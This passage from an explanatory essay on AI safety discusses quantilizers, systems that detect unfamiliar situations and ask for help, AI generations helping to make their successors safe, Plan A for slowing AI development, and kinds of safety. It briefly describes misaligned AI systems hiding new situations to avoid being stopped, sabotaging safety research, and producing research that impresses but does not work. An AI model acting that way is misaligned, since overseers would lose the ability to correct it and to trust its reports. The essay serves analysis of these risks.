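| Top fraction $q$ | Average score | Limit on disasters at first | Limit after the change |
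|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the operators) | 0 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1% | 100% |

New options can cause such a change in two ways. If the developers keep the old distribution, the system will never use the self-repairing machines, because no operator ever did, but familiar actions may now have different effects. For example, restarting every controller simultaneously might previously have dimmed the lights for a minute, but now it might give the machines control of the grid. If the developers instead add actions that use the machines, they have no record of how often those actions do harm. In both cases the inequality still holds, but people no longer know the value of its right-hand side.

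Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful plan. Suppose a disaster requires six independent steps, each of which the operators take one time in 1,000. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses each step separately, each step can become ten times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely. The system could choose among whole plans instead, but the developers would then need a trusted record of such plans.

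Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has a research agenda for systems that detect unfamiliar situations. He argues that nobody can write a reward in advance that is right for every situation. When a system detects an unfamiliar situation, it should be cautious, for example by asking for help or taking an action known to be safe. This could work for an option that nobody foresaw, because the system only has to detect that the option is new.

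It would be hard to make a system reliably ask for help in new situations without overwhelming people. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten of them involve something new. If it notices 95 per cent of those and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary decisions for new ones, it will ask for help about 109 times a day, and about 100 of those requests will be unnecessary. It will still miss about one new situation every two days. People who approve a hundred unnecessary requests a day may soon approve everything. A misaligned system would also have a reason not to ask, because people might stop it from using a new option.

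### Using each generation to make the next one safer

People don't have to foresee every new option themselves if trustworthy AI systems can help them foresee the next few. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith hopes that safe systems will help design their successors, or warn people if they can't make those successors safe. He thinks systems that are not yet superintelligent could do much of this work. If they follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots do, people might get a huge amount of safety research from them. In the forty-year story, a system like this might have realised that the machines would end the other systems' need for people, and advised the housing laboratory to wait.

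Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 5 per cent chance of going catastrophically wrong. Over ten generations, the total risk is 40 per cent. If each safe generation helps halve the risk from the next, the total is just under 10 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the first few generations, which people have to make safe with little help from earlier systems.

The same process could make matters worse if an early generation is misaligned. A deceptive system might sabotage the research, and one that wanted high ratings might produce safety research that impressed people but didn't work. Conitzer also doubts that an AI only slightly more capable than people would be much better than they are at knowing how the world looks to a superintelligent AI. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems will always find a way to make a more powerful successor safe. If the systems report that they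 can't, people can decide not to build it, provided that people are able to stop.

### Plan A

Competition makes it hard to stop, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts, published *AI 2040*, which proposes a plan to address this problem, called Plan A. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments step in, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the most dangerous part of AI development, which might otherwise take a single year, over perhaps a decade.

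Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes the agreement. Countries would limit the speed of AI research and make their companies publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up. If the deal broke down, everyone would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The equipment for checking them would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

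An earlier, stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue safely, while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to check compliance.

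Kokotajlo wants more time because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. OpenAI could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because somebody noticed it. He doubts that human researchers alone could make superintelligence safe within a decade. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers as good as human ones and a hundred times as fast, he thinks the work might take a few years. Plan A therefore includes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than the top human experts, and the pause can continue until the problem is solved.

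AI systems' options would keep growing during a pause in AI capabilities. In the scenario, robots build the houses, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the economy can double in as little as a year. Five years of growth at that rate would make the economy 32 times as large. During that time, AI systems could gain enormous authority and might stop needing human labour, without becoming any more intelligent. This is how the systems in the forty-year story become dangerous. The newer data centres would also become harder to destroy as people came to rely on them for food and housing.

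Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs before their own. As one of his smaller proposals, he suggests that they use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. This makes sense if the main danger is a sudden jump in intelligence. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, however, it could increase the danger by making society depend on AI sooner. Plan A would protect better against this if it also slowed the handover of essential work until people had good evidence about the systems' goals. Its openness about research would help people gather that evidence.

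Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the familiar objection that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on. The plan addresses this with a joint agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow China.

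Delay also has a downside. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader complained that slower progress would postpone useful inventions and make the world worse for no reason. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million people would die because of a ten-year delay. Plan A would avoid some of this loss because research and growth would continue quickly. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, its present capabilities would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. Another reader wanted more detail in the plan on what to do if AI stops speeding up its own development.

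Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like the plan at between 5 and 20 per cent, though Lawfare reports that he has changed his estimate once. Even with adoption, he thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If the chance would otherwise be 50 per cent, adopting the plan would cut it by 35 percentage points. Because adoption is unlikely, the plan lowers the overall risk by only about 2 to 7 points.

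### Safe for how long?

Carlsmith distinguishes several things people might mean when they call AI safe. *Near-term safety* means people don't lose control of AI in roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. *Safety at all scales* means they could also go on to build the most powerful AI possible without losing control of it. *Permanent safety* means they are forever secure against losing control.

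Carlsmith's own aim is more limited. He wants people to build superintelligent AI that they can use safely, and then to get its help with whatever comes next. This would not guarantee even near-term safety, because another company might already have lost control of a different system. He thinks trying to secure permanent safety now would be an attempt to control the future too tightly. He would rather leave the next generation in a good position to solve the problems they will face.

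The society in the forty-year story had something very like near-term safety, but this did not protect it in the end. Safety at all scales might not have been enough either, because it concerns more powerful AI, and the danger in the story came from a new machine. Permanent safety would have been enough, but nobody knows how to achieve it. Without it, people will have to recheck their AI systems before each invention that gives the systems a new kind of option.
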